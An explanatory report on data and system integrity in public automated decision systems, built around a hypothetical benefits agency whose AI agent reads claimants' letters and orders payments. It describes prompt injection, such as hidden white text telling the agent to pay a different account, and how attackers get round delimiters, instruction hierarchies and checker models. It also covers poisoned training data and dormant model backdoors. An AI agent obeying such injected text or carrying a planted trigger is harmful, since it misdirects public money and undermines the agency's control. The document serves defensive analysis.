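# Data security, system integrity and the ban on backdoors in public automated decision systems

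## Public decision systems and what integrity means for them

Public bodies use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, which judge hears a case, which invoices the treasury pays, where police patrol and which targets an army strikes. An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines such decisions about people or public resources. Some of these systems consist of a few hundred lines of rules. Others contain an AI model, and some are agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as looking up a record or ordering a payment, rather than only returning text or a score.

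A public decision system has integrity if the software it is running is the software the public body approved, and if it works from the records it should. People subject to its decisions rely on this but cannot see it. A backdoor, a deliberate, hidden feature that gives someone access or influence the system's user did not agree to, is one way to destroy integrity. Whether the law should ever tolerate a backdoor in a public system depends partly on what it means for a system to be intact, and security engineers have given several answers to that question since the 1970s.

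### A benefits agency and its parts

A hypothetical agency pays a housing benefit, and its system decides 2,000 claims a day. Claimants fill in a web form and upload payslips and a tenancy agreement. Rules written in code compare income with a limit and calculate the amount. A trained model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an error, and an AI agent reads the uploaded documents, checks the tax register and orders the payment. About 100 more claims a day score above 0.80 and go to a caseworker. Nobody reads the other 2,000 before the payment or refusal is sent.

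| Part | In the benefits system | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant records | Income, rent, household, bank account | Claimants, through the form; caseworkers; database administrators, directly |
| Rules in code | The income limit and the formula for the amount | The agency's developers; the software contractor |
| Trained models | The scoring model; the language model inside the agent | The supplier; anyone who can add to the training data; administrators who can replace the file |
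| Instructions and settings | The agent's written instructions; the 0.80 threshold | Operations staff, often without a new software release |
| Tools | Tax-register lookup, letters, payment orders | Developers; the other public bodies that run the registers |
| Logs | Inputs, scores, tool calls and decisions | The logging program, which adds entries; administrators, who may be able to delete them |

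The right-hand column is the main concern, because moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 takes a few keystrokes and could remove most of the human review. Every row also depends on underlying layers. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025) point out in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* that integrity can fail at any layer, from the bits in the hardware through files and machine-learning frameworks to the screen a person looks at.

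The supplier does not write the scoring model the way a developer writes a rule, but trains it on past claims whose outcome the agency already knows. The model starts as a large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less arbitrary values. A training program feeds in the past claims, compares the model's score with the known outcome, and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many rounds the scores track the outcomes, and the supplier saves the weights as a file. A lawyer who opened that file would find no rule in it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that this matters for security, because a scanning tool can flag an altered line of code, but poisoned training examples can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system.

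The agent's language model also takes written instructions, such as "pay only to the account on file". Developers put them in a system prompt, a text that comes before everything else the model receives. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a program passes the model the system prompt, the task and the history so far. The model either answers or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the program makes it, adds the result to the history and repeats the loop. The model can only request a payment, so the program can refuse it. But the program also joins the whole history into one string, so the agency's instructions and a claimant's letter reach the model through the same channel.

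To detect whether someone has swapped the weights file overnight, the agency would usually use a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same one. The agency records the hash when it approves the model, then recomputes it every morning and compares the two. Cruder checks can miss changes. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the example of a single parity bit, which detects a change to an odd number of bits but misses a change to an even number.

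An intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded hash, so agencies also use digital signatures. The official who approves the model signs the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but nobody can forge it without the private key. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from several governments' cyber security agencies, recommends signing the data used to train and operate AI systems and keeping a verifiable record of where it came from, known as provenance tracking. Hashes and signatures do not prevent changes. As Shirey notes, an integrity service can only detect and report a change, unless the system is free of errors and no malicious user has access. If the supplier's training data was poisoned before the official signed the model, the signature will still verify.

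### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security courses teach three aims, confidentiality, integrity and availability, under the initials CIA. NIST's *information security*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, takes its definitions from federal statute. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Availability means timely and reliable access to information. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", to which the statute adds authenticity and non-repudiation. Non-repudiation means that people cannot credibly deny having sent or signed something.

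Confidentiality fails if a clerk sells the list of claimants, and availability fails if the website is down on the day the rent is due. If somebody changes the bank account on forty files, integrity fails, and the agency will pay the wrong people even though it pays on time and leaks nothing. Success on the other two aims can even make matters worse, since encrypting corrupted data locks in the errors, as Ottenheimer and Schneier (2025) observe in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*.

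Banerjee and Aarne think that, of confidentiality, integrity and availability, integrity is the most neglected in AI. Companies have a commercial reason to maintain availability because outages cost them revenue, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for keeping model weights secret, but they find no equivalent for integrity. Because they are arguing for government programmes to fill that gap, they can be expected to emphasise it. Still, altered weights are harder to notice than an outage and can affect a system's output for months.

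### A narrow sense and a wide one

The statute leaves open what counts as "improper", and writers disagree about it. *The Age of Integrity* (2025), an essay in *IEEE Security & Privacy* by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, sets out a narrow and a broad reading of integrity. In the narrow sense, integrity means that nobody tampers with data in transit or in storage. Examples of attacks on it are removing an entry from a criminal record and killing a patient by deleting an allergy from the medical file. In the broad sense, integrity means that data are accurate from the moment of collection, through every use and transformation, until deletion. Honest mistakes are then also breaches of integrity, and so is a system's failure to guarantee accuracy, just as a website that leaves personal data exposed has breached privacy even if no one looked.

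There is a good case for the wide sense of integrity. A family that loses its rent money suffers much the same harm whether an intruder or a typist was responsible, and some of the same safeguards, such as backups, logs and the ability to undo changes, help with both. But the wide sense covers very different problems. Ottenheimer and Schneier's list of integrity failures includes the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian hackers got malicious code into a software package that went to 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies. It also includes the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in 1999 because one program calculated in pound-seconds and another treated the results as newton-seconds, and an image generator that kept drawing chief executives as white men. Sabotage, unit errors and stereotypes need different remedies, so an agency that calls them all integrity failures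 still has to work out which one it has.

Official definitions are no more consistent. NIST's *integrity* entry collects more than twenty. Most concern unauthorised alteration, but one, from an old Defense Department standard, requires computerised data to match the source documents and be free of both accidental and malicious change. Shirey distinguishes three kinds of integrity more clearly. Data integrity concerns whether stored values stay constant, source integrity concerns confidence in where they came from, and correctness integrity concerns whether the information they represent is accurate. He warns that the last term is neither well known nor precisely defined.

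From here on, "integrity" on its own has the narrow sense, extended from data to the whole system. A system has integrity if its data, code, weights, settings and procedures are authentic, and only authorised people change them, in authorised ways. Backdoors, unauthorised changes and the laws against them all concern integrity in this sense. This report calls the wide sense "correctness" and returns to it when discussing how to check the decisions themselves.

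### Biba: nothing flows upward

The first of the two classical models comes from military computing. Biba (1977) wrote *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* for the US Air Force at a time when formal security policies dealt with who may see information. He gave the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Logistics in a national emergency depend on it, so hardly anybody should be able to change it. Yet everybody may look at it, and no single secrecy level can express both rules.

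So Biba gave every process, and every store of data or code, an integrity level. For stored information the level reflects how much damage sabotage could do; for a process it depends on how far its user can be trusted and on what the task needs. Write L(x) for the level of x. His strict integrity policy then has three rules:

- a process s may read an object o only if L(s) ≤ L(o);
- s may modify o only if L(o) ≤ L(s);
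- s may call on another process t only if L(t) ≤ L(s).

Suppose a process s reads an object o₁ and writes to an object o₂. The reading rule gives L(s) ≤ L(o₁) and the writing rule gives L(o₂) ≤ L(s), so L(o₂) ≤ L(o₁). The same holds at every further step, so information never ends up somewhere more trusted than where it started, no matter how many processes handle it.

In the benefits system, the rules, the weights, the payment ledger and the decision program could be at level 3, records that a caseworker has verified at level 2, and whatever claimants upload at level 1. The writing rule then does what the agency wants, because it stops the program behind the web form from changing the income limit. But the reading rule makes the system unusable, because it stops the decision program at level 3 from reading claims at level 1.

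Biba recognized this drawback and also described looser policies. Under the low-water-mark policy, a process may read anything, but reading something less trusted lowers the process to that level, so the new L(s) is the minimum of L(s) and L(o). After reading one uploaded letter, the decision program drops to level 1 and can no longer write to the ledger, and only a restart restores its level. Biba called this "rather disagreeable behavior". His ring policy removes the restriction on reading but keeps the limits on writing and calling, so each program has to vet its own inputs.

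The low-water mark suits AI agents rather well. The defence in *ClawMMU* (2026) gives any memory that an agent derives from several inputs the lowest authority among those inputs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) restates Biba for the same setting, so that a model that has read untrusted data drops to a lower level and may not then authorise a high-integrity action. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a claimant's letter might contain white text telling the agent to pay a different account. If the data is labelled, the program around the model refuses the payment order as long as the letter is in the history, regardless of how the letter has affected the model.

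FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works on this principle. With suitable policies, it stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. With the policy checks switched off, every design they tested, including FIDES, let practical attacks through, so the protection came from those checks and not from the model. The agency still has a difficulty, because it eventually has to make payments in response to letters from strangers.

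### Clark and Wilson: a controlled way in

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson made a formal model of two old accounting practices that guard against fraud and error. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which users may change protected data only by running approved procedures that take it from one valid state to another, much as double-entry bookkeeping makes a clerk balance every entry with a second one. The second is separation of duties, which divides an operation so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one employee authorises a purchase, another records the delivery, and a third approves the payment.

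In the model, the system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure, and the data items the user may change with it. A caseworker may therefore run "correct income" on the files assigned to her, but has no general right to write to the claimant database. Every procedure records enough in an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did, and separate verification procedures test whether the data are in a valid state. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

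One rule addresses the problem left by Biba's strict policy by requiring any procedure that takes outside input to either turn each possible input into valid protected data or reject it. At the benefits agency, an intake procedure would accept a stated income only if it is a number, falls in a plausible range and agrees with the tax register. It would return anything else or send it to a caseworker. Settings are handled similarly. A policy officer proposes a new threshold, a colleague approves it, and a release procedure installs it and writes the log entry. For a change of bank account, one caseworker enters the new number and another confirms it.

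The Clark–Wilson model fits a benefits office far better than Biba's levels do, but it relies heavily on certification. A competent reviewer can certify an intake procedure with a dozen branches, but nobody can yet certify a language model for every possible letter. Costa and colleagues partly address this with a quarantined model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as a single figure for the monthly rent. The figure may be false, but it leaves little room for an instruction. Separation of duties also appears in agent design. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which names both Biba and Clark–Wilson as precursors, describes a scheme in which a remembered item gains authority only when at least two independent parties corroborate it.

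These measures all guard against outsiders, namely the claimants. In their threat model, Costa and colleagues assume that the language model, the system prompt and the tool descriptions can be trusted. Biba likewise left threats from inside a subsystem to program verification, and separation of duties fails when the people it separates collude. An administrator who secretly edits the system prompt, or a supplier who ships a model with a hidden trigger, is tampering with a component that is assumed to be trustworthy.

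### Intact, accurate, fair, aligned

Biba took from the dictionary the idea that a person of integrity behaves consistently with some standard, whether or not the standard is good. Suppose the agency's board approves a rule that spreads last year's income evenly over twelve months. A woman who earned well until June and has had nothing since appears to have enough income, so the system refuses her. Every file matches its signature and every change went through two officials, so the system has full integrity, but the decision is unfair and measures her need poorly. She needs an appeal or a better rule, since tighter security would only protect the bad rule.

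A trained model can go wrong in a similar way without anyone approving a bad rule. Say the supplier trained the scoring model partly to keep the caseworkers' queue short, and it learned to give complicated claims low scores. The weights are still exactly the ones the agency approved. This is a failure of alignment, the match between what an AI system does and what the people responsible for it intend. Biba could set such failures aside because he assumed that somebody had already established that the system behaved properly, so integrity only had to keep it that way. That assumption is shaky for weights, so knowing that a system is unchanged since approval is less reassuring than it was in 1977. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, which also rules out a supplier's employee deliberately planting the same scoring habit before the agency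 ever saw the model. The two models might behave identically, and someone would need to know how each acquired the habit to distinguish the integrity failure from the alignment failure.

Conversely, a system can be tampered with and still decide correctly. Suppose a contractor with access to the code adds a line approving any claim from his brother-in-law's address. The brother-in-law has not claimed yet, and all of today's 2,000 decisions are right, so an audit of outcomes would find nothing. But integrity failed when the contractor added the line, because the agency no longer controls what the system will do next week. This is a failure of integrity even in Schneier's wide sense, since nothing now guarantees that the system is accurate.

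Definitions of integrity differ on whether an honest typing error violates it. If an authorized caseworker reads 1,200 on a payslip and types 2,100 into the approved screen, the system is still intact in the narrow sense, because the database has kept exactly what she entered. It is not intact in the wide sense or under the old Defense Department standard, because the record does not match the source document. In Shirey's terms, the error is a failure of correctness integrity. If she had accidentally overwritten a correct figure, data integrity in his sense would have failed too, since it covers accidental changes. Hashes and signatures would not help this claimant, because they would only show that the 2,100 had not changed since it was entered. A match against the tax register or a second caseworker might catch the error. Clark and Wilson wanted separation of duties partly for this reason.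 A computer normally cannot observe what somebody earns, so the agency has to rely on different people handling different parts of the job to keep its records consistent with the facts.

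## Why integrity matters more as systems act on their own

A caseworker who reads a draft payment order may notice that the bank account belongs to somebody else. If an agent sends the order itself, she never sees it. Several security researchers have built an argument on this difference. They hold that the less people review what a system does, the more depends on nobody having tampered with it. The argument has five premises:

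- Autonomous systems act on data that no person has reread. People sometimes notice a lapse of integrity, Ottenheimer and Schneier argue, whereas an autonomous system may miss the warning signs and make the breach far worse.
- One fault repeats across every decision it touches. Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, give an extreme case, in which a single poisoned piece of training data affects millions of applications.
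- Actions are harder to undo than advice. Schneier came close to saying this in a conference talk covered in SC Media's *We're entering the age of 'integrous' systems* (2026): "When computers have write access to the world, correctness is paramount."
- Corruption can lie unnoticed between training and use, sometimes for years, as Schneier and Raghavan point out.
- Many offices share a few models, so one compromise can reach them all. Banerjee and Aarne rely on this premise most.

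All five concern how much damage a given corruption does. Banerjee and Aarne add that autonomy makes an attack more likely. They write that if North Korea learned that US agencies were handing bureaucratic work to AI agents, it would have a strong incentive to backdoor those agents.

The argument matters in practice only if governments let software act on its own, and the published figures show little about whether they do. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young finding that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. In the year to August 2023, the number of Defense Department AI contracts rose from 254 to 657, and their potential value rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion. Adoption has clearly been fast, but these figures don't measure how many decisions take effect without anybody reading them. The 64% includes employees who ask a chatbot to redraft a letter as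 well as any who let an agent pay invoices, and the contract figures are three years old.

### Counting the altered decisions

The number of decisions an attacker alters is the number made per day, times the share altered, times the days until discovery. Suppose somebody bribes a clerk who decides 20 cases a day, and she alters 5% of them. If her office finds out after 30 days, she will have altered 20 × 0.05 × 30 = 30 decisions. The hypothetical benefits system decides 2,000 claims a day, so the same share and delay would give 2,000 × 0.05 × 30 = 3,000 altered decisions.

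This comparison is a little unfair to the software, because without it the agency would need 100 such clerks. If each makes honest mistakes in 5% of cases, the office also issues 3,000 wrong decisions in 30 days. People who object that clerks make mistakes too are therefore right about the totals, and a good system may well make fewer mistakes than the clerks did. But a briber who wants 3,000 altered decisions from the clerks has to recruit all 100, and any one of them may report him. In the automated system, he may need only one administrator to change one file.

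A uniform error may be easier to find and correct than a hundred clerks' separate habits, since one search turns up every case. Two incidents on Ottenheimer and Schneier's list suggest that this depends on whether someone is hiding the error. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, a failure that was obvious without an audit. The attackers who corrupted SolarWinds' software deliberately stayed hidden for 14 months. In that time, an attacker who altered only 0.1% of the benefits agency's claims, or two a day, would have altered about 850. A caseworker who rereads 20 random decisions a day would need about 50 days on average to draw the first altered one, and she would still have to recognise it.

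Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that many AI models do not behave identically when given the same input twice. A fault in the income formula affects every claim that meets its conditions, and an auditor can reproduce it by running the claim again. But a fault in the agent's language model may appear in one run of a claim and not in the next, which makes it less damaging per claim than the second premise assumes, but harder to confirm.

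### What an agency can take back

The calculation treats all altered decisions alike, although some are easy to reverse. If a model only recommends a payment, an official can reject the recommendation before any money is paid. Once an agent has made the payment, the agency has to recover the money from someone who has probably moved it. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the agency can pay the claimant later with interest, but she may already have lost her flat.

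A clerk's payment is just as hard to recover as an agent's, but autonomy removes the time between proposal and effect when someone might have intervened. An agency can restore some of that time, for instance by holding the first payment to any new account for three days. But a delay would defeat the purpose in Schneier's own examples from the talk, which were braking distances and the response of an electricity grid. Ottenheimer and Schneier also list the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight control repeatedly pushed the nose down in 2018 because of faulty sensor data, leading to a fatal crash. Pilots were in the cockpit, so having people present does not by itself make an action reversible.

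### Text that an agent takes as a command

An attacker without access to the agency's computers can still corrupt an agent that reads letters by using a prompt injection, such as a line of white text in a tenancy agreement. Schneier and Raghavan credit the programmer Simon Willison with identifying this class of attack in 2022.

The attack works because the model receives the agency's instructions and the fraudster's in the same string of text, and nothing in that string reliably gives the agency's instructions more authority. If the model follows the fraudster's instructions and the program around it does not check the payment request, the agency sends the money.

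Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Today's language models have no equivalent, and Schneier and Raghavan describe how attackers can get around each of the usual substitutes. If developers put markers around untrusted text, the attacker can write markers too. If they tell the model that some instructions outrank others, the attacker can claim the higher rank. If they add a second model to check the first, the attacker can target that one as well. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that prompt injection may be unsolvable in current models. Rescorla similarly argues that any third-party input makes an agent's behaviour untrustworthy, so designers should assume that it will misbehave and limit the damage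 it can do.

Biba's strict reading rule forbids the agent from reading a stranger's letter, but the agency bought the agent to read letters. Schneier and Raghavan make the same point using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. A pilot gains an advantage by going through the loop faster than his opponent, but speed doesn't help an agent if its opponent writes the text it reads. Speed also leaves the agent less time to verify that text.

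None of this changes any files, so the morning hash check would pass. It is still a failure of integrity in the narrow sense, because a claimant has in effect edited the agent's instructions, which only the agency's staff may do. Clerks fall for forged letters too, but they know that claimants cannot give them orders. The damage from one letter is often limited to one claim, but if the agent keeps notes between claims, the injected line can get into those notes and affect how it handles other people's cases.

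Schneier and Raghavan's pessimism applies more to the model than to the whole system. Microsoft's FIDES stopped the attacks with policy checks around a model that remained vulnerable. Schneier and Raghavan would presumably answer that FIDES did so by giving up capability, since they say an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. That may be a perfectly good trade-off for an agency that pays rent.

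### The strike on Minab

The most heavily reported recent case of an AI-assisted system working from a bad record is the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. No one has reported any tampering. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*; Iranian state media put the dead at 182. In those 24 hours, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, command and intelligence software built on Palantir technology.

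The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and satellite images showed public entrances and a painted sports field. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the building a military target when it reached the command running the war, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings (The New York Times, 2026). An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Reviewers looked at the building several times after that, and nobody updated the entry. CNN's sources also say that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date, and two of the sources told Cohen that the reason was "expediency"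 (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

Accounts differ on the role of AI in the Minab school strike. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame the people who compiled the target lists, and suggest that software comparing old and new images might have prevented the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

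No published official findings settle the matter. An unnamed official said in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. A formal investigation followed. Its findings went to US Central Command in April, according to Cohen, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Even a full report might leave the role of AI unclear. A spokesperson told journalists looking into a different strike that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

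On these accounts, the database held what authorised analysts had entered, but that information was wrong. The case still bears on tampering, because a forged label would have looked the same as a stale one to everyone who used the database later. An enemy who could change one field in it could have directed a missile at a school. The case is weaker evidence about autonomy, since commanders approved the strikes and, if CNN's sources are right, had warnings available to them. Mistakes of this kind also predate Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

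### Whether reviewers catch such errors

In Minab, people reviewed the decision repeatedly and still missed the error. This weakens the obvious objection to the first premise, that people still review the decisions that matter most. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But unless they compared current satellite images with older ones, they had little reason to doubt the record. There is also an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it.

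Time was also short. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams worked in parallel and some targets had been on lists for years. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that reviewers get exceedingly little time and that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told him that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis thinks AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up that error, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

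This is thin evidence about reviewers in general. It comes from one disaster, largely through anonymous officials who may want to shift blame. It also can't show how often review works, because nobody has published a count of the wrong targets that reviewers removed. A proper test would plant known false records among genuine ones and count how many of the false ones reviewers catch. The public accounts of Minab describe no such test, but they make it plausible that reviewers seldom catch a false record when that record is all they have to go on.

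The benefits agency has the same weakness. A caseworker who sees only the figures the agent saw will tend to agree with it, though she might disagree if she telephoned the landlord. The scoring model also chooses which claims she sees, so an attacker who controls that model can keep his claims out of her queue. Rereading all 2,000 of a day's decisions at ten minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 44 full-time caseworkers, and avoiding that expense was presumably one reason for automating.

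### Old corruption and shared models

Schneier and Raghavan describe corruption as frozen into a model, since an attacker can poison the training data now and exploit the result years later. The delay limits the threat somewhat. Dormant corruption alters no decisions, so the days in the calculation start only when the attacker begins to use it. The attacker also has to guess which model the agency will buy and hope that the corruption survives further training. But the agency tests the model while the corruption is dormant, so it finds nothing wrong and signs the corrupted file.

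To illustrate the danger of shared models, Banerjee and Aarne imagine that in 2028 AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. In their scenario, Chinese intelligence poisons one widely used coding agent, and the agent's developer takes nine months to notice. Such concentration is plausible. Rescorla counts three main developers of leading closed models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and finds them roughly level. These models run on infrastructure that the provider controls, so an agency that rents one cannot compute a hash of the weights and has to trust the provider.

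It is less clear whether sharing a model makes things worse on average. Suppose 40 agencies the size of the benefits office each face a 1% yearly chance of a compromise that alters 3,000 decisions. With 40 separate models, the expected damage is 40 × 0.01 × 3,000 = 1,200 decisions a year. With one shared model and the same 1% chance, it is 0.01 × 120,000, which is also 1,200. A large supplier can probably protect one model better than 40 agencies can protect their own, which would reduce the expected damage. But a successful attack on the shared model would alter 40 times as many decisions, and this will attract more capable attackers. Sharing certainly changes the worst case, because a single compromise then affects all 40 agencies at once and leaves no unaffected agency to compare results with.

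### Where secrecy or uptime comes first

Ottenheimer and Schneier go beyond these premises when they call integrity the core organising principle of AI security. Confidentiality comes first in a register of protected witnesses, because a leaked address may get someone killed and nobody can make it secret again. An emergency dispatch service may do better with a slightly unreliable system than with none, so availability may matter more there.

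Autonomy also increases the risk to confidentiality. *CIMemories*, a benchmark whose abstract Schneier on Security reproduced in August 2026, tests whether models with long-term memory reveal personal details in the wrong context. As the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, the share of details that OpenAI's older model GPT-5 wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. An agent that handles thousands of claims could therefore reveal more personal details, as well as make wrong payments more often.

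An operator sometimes has to give up availability to protect integrity. Ottenheimer and Schneier recount that in 2023 a corrupted database file led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt all departing flights. The FAA accepted a nationwide loss of availability rather than let aircraft take off on data it could not trust. A benefits agency that found an unexplained change in its weights file on the day claimants' rent was due would face a harder choice, because stopping payments would also hurt the claimants.

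## What counts as a backdoor

A benefits agency might find an unexplained change in its decision program that lets one of its contractor's developers approve claims without logging in. The contractor says the code was left over from testing, and the agency calls it a backdoor. A contract or statute that forbids backdoors is of little use unless someone can settle that dispute.

Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, could find no academic paper that set out to define the term "backdoor", and complained that the computing profession took a "know it when I see it" approach. He proposed his own test, and Thomas and Francillon later gave a more formal definition in *Backdoors* (2018). The two agree on the obvious cases but differ on several that matter to public bodies.

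### What the developer built and what the user expects

Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor as "an intentional construct contained within a system that serves to compromise its expected security". A backdoor does this by giving access to functions or information that the system otherwise protects. They argue that every backdoor has four components and stops working if any one is missing.

One of their examples is a flaw in D-Link routers nicknamed "Joel's backdoor". The router's settings page normally asks for a password. The *input source* is the network connection, because the intruder's request arrives there. The *trigger* is a line of code that compares the browser name in the request with a fixed string, which contains the words "joel backdoor" spelled backwards. The *payload* is the jump past the password check, and the *privileged state* is that of a logged-in administrator. A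 backdoor can also use the system clock as its input source and open on a certain date, without anyone sending a request.

These four components describe the mechanism but do not establish that anyone intended it. To address intent, Thomas and Francillon model a system as a finite state machine, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, final states, a set of conditions, and a function δ that gives the next state for each state and condition. They then compare several machines for the same system, which represent it as its developer understands it, as it actually runs, and as its user expects it to run. An analyst who takes the program apart builds another machine, and has found a backdoor once that machine contains the trigger, the payload and a path that joins them to normal operation.

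| What the analyst found | In the developer's view | In the actual system | In the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented administrator access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional backdoor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Cannot tell | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | No | Yes | No |

An intentional backdoor differs from a deniable one in the step from trigger to payload. In the D-Link router, somebody wrote that step into the code, which nobody could have done by accident. A programmer could instead copy the user's name into a space in memory that is too small, so that a long enough name overwrites the memory next to it and lets the sender take over the program. Programmers often make this mistake by accident, and Thomas and Francillon accept that a planted bug and an accidental one are identical when judged by the code alone.

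An investigator then has to look elsewhere for evidence of intent. Version records may show who inserted a change and when, as they did after a failed attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003. Code is also suspicious if it never runs in normal operation and only raises someone's privileges. Thomas and Francillon admit that such evidence relies on human judgement and is not conclusive. The problem may be smaller in practice, since all eleven real backdoors they examined had an explicit step from trigger to payload. However, analysts had found those eleven by hand, and they would tend to miss a backdoor well disguised as a bug.

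### Intent, consent and access

Zdziarski asks three questions about a component, and it is a backdoor only if the answer to all of them is yes:

- **Intent:** does it behave in a way that subverts the purposes disclosed to the computer's owner?
- **Consent:** is it active without the owner's consent? An owner who cannot switch it off has not consented.
- **Access:** does somebody whom the manufacturer has not disclosed control it?

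The access question narrows the term considerably. Zdziarski does not count the MyDoom worm as a backdoor, although it deceived the people who opened it and infected about a million machines. The variants he considered carried out a fixed attack on one company's website, and nobody could control them. He classes the Code Red II worm as a backdoor because it installed a means of remote control. However, MyDoom's original version also opened infected machines to remote control, so it was a backdoor by his own test.

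Zdziarski's test differs most clearly from Thomas and Francillon's over disclosure. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let law enforcement decrypt them. The press reported this widely, but AT&T's manual for the telephone device that contained the chip did not mention it. Thomas and Francillon allow different users to have different expectations, so the chip was a backdoor for a user who trusted the manual but not for one who had read the newspapers. Zdziarski disregards the press reports, so he considers the chip a backdoor for every user. His rule suits public procurement better, because a court can read a manual or a contract but cannot easily establish what an agency's staff had heard.

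If a government openly forces a means of access on every user, though, he calls it a "surveillance tool" rather than a backdoor, and considers it much worse. Whether a state should have such access is therefore a separate question from what to call it.

The definitions also refer to different people. Thomas and Francillon's user is anyone who uses or examines the system, while Zdziarski's owner is whoever is entitled to control access. At the benefits agency, the user could be a caseworker and the owner the agency itself. The difference had serious consequences in the British Post Office's Horizon system, where the supplier's staff could alter branch accounts without the knowledge of the branch managers responsible for those accounts.

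### Leftovers, updates, buses and trains

| Case | Thomas and Francillon | Zdziarski |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten debugging account | Backdoor | Yes on consent and access; intent disputable |
| Documented update channel | No: the user expects it | No on all three, while it carries only what the vendor disclosed |
| Remote diagnostics in Oslo's buses | Turns on what the operator expected | Probably no on all three |
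| Locks in Newag trains, as researchers describe them | Input source, trigger and payload present; privileged state doubtful | Yes on intent and consent; access arguable |
| Documented emergency stop | No: the user expects it | No on all three |
| Emergency stop known only to the vendor | Backdoor | Yes on all three |

The contractor's "leftover testing aid" belongs in the top row. Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers often describe such finds as accidental, and they give the excuse little weight. Somebody typed a name and password into the program, so the step to the payload is explicit and the manufacturer should answer for it. However, their model treats the developer as one person, so it doesn't separate the company's view of the system from that of a programmer who created the account in 2019 and left without telling anyone.

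Zdziarski would hesitate over intent, judging by his treatment of file relay, a service on Apple's iPhones. It ran on millions of devices without their owners' knowledge and bypassed backup encryption. Apple said its purpose was to collect diagnostic information. Zdziarski concluded that the service met his criteria for consent and access, but he left open whether Apple had meant to defeat its own encryption or had designed a diagnostic tool badly.

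A vendor's update channel works much like one of Thomas and Francillon's textbook backdoors. In their example, a program runs whatever code comes with a request if the request names a particular hidden address. An update channel likewise waits for a message from a particular sender and then installs new code. It is legitimate because the agency knows about it and wants the updates. According to Zdziarski, the channel becomes a backdoor if the vendor, or a government with a secret court order, uses it to install spyware, because it then no longer serves its disclosed purpose. If a criminal breaks into the channel, Zdziarski calls it a compromised mechanism, although the code that the criminal installs may itself be a backdoor.

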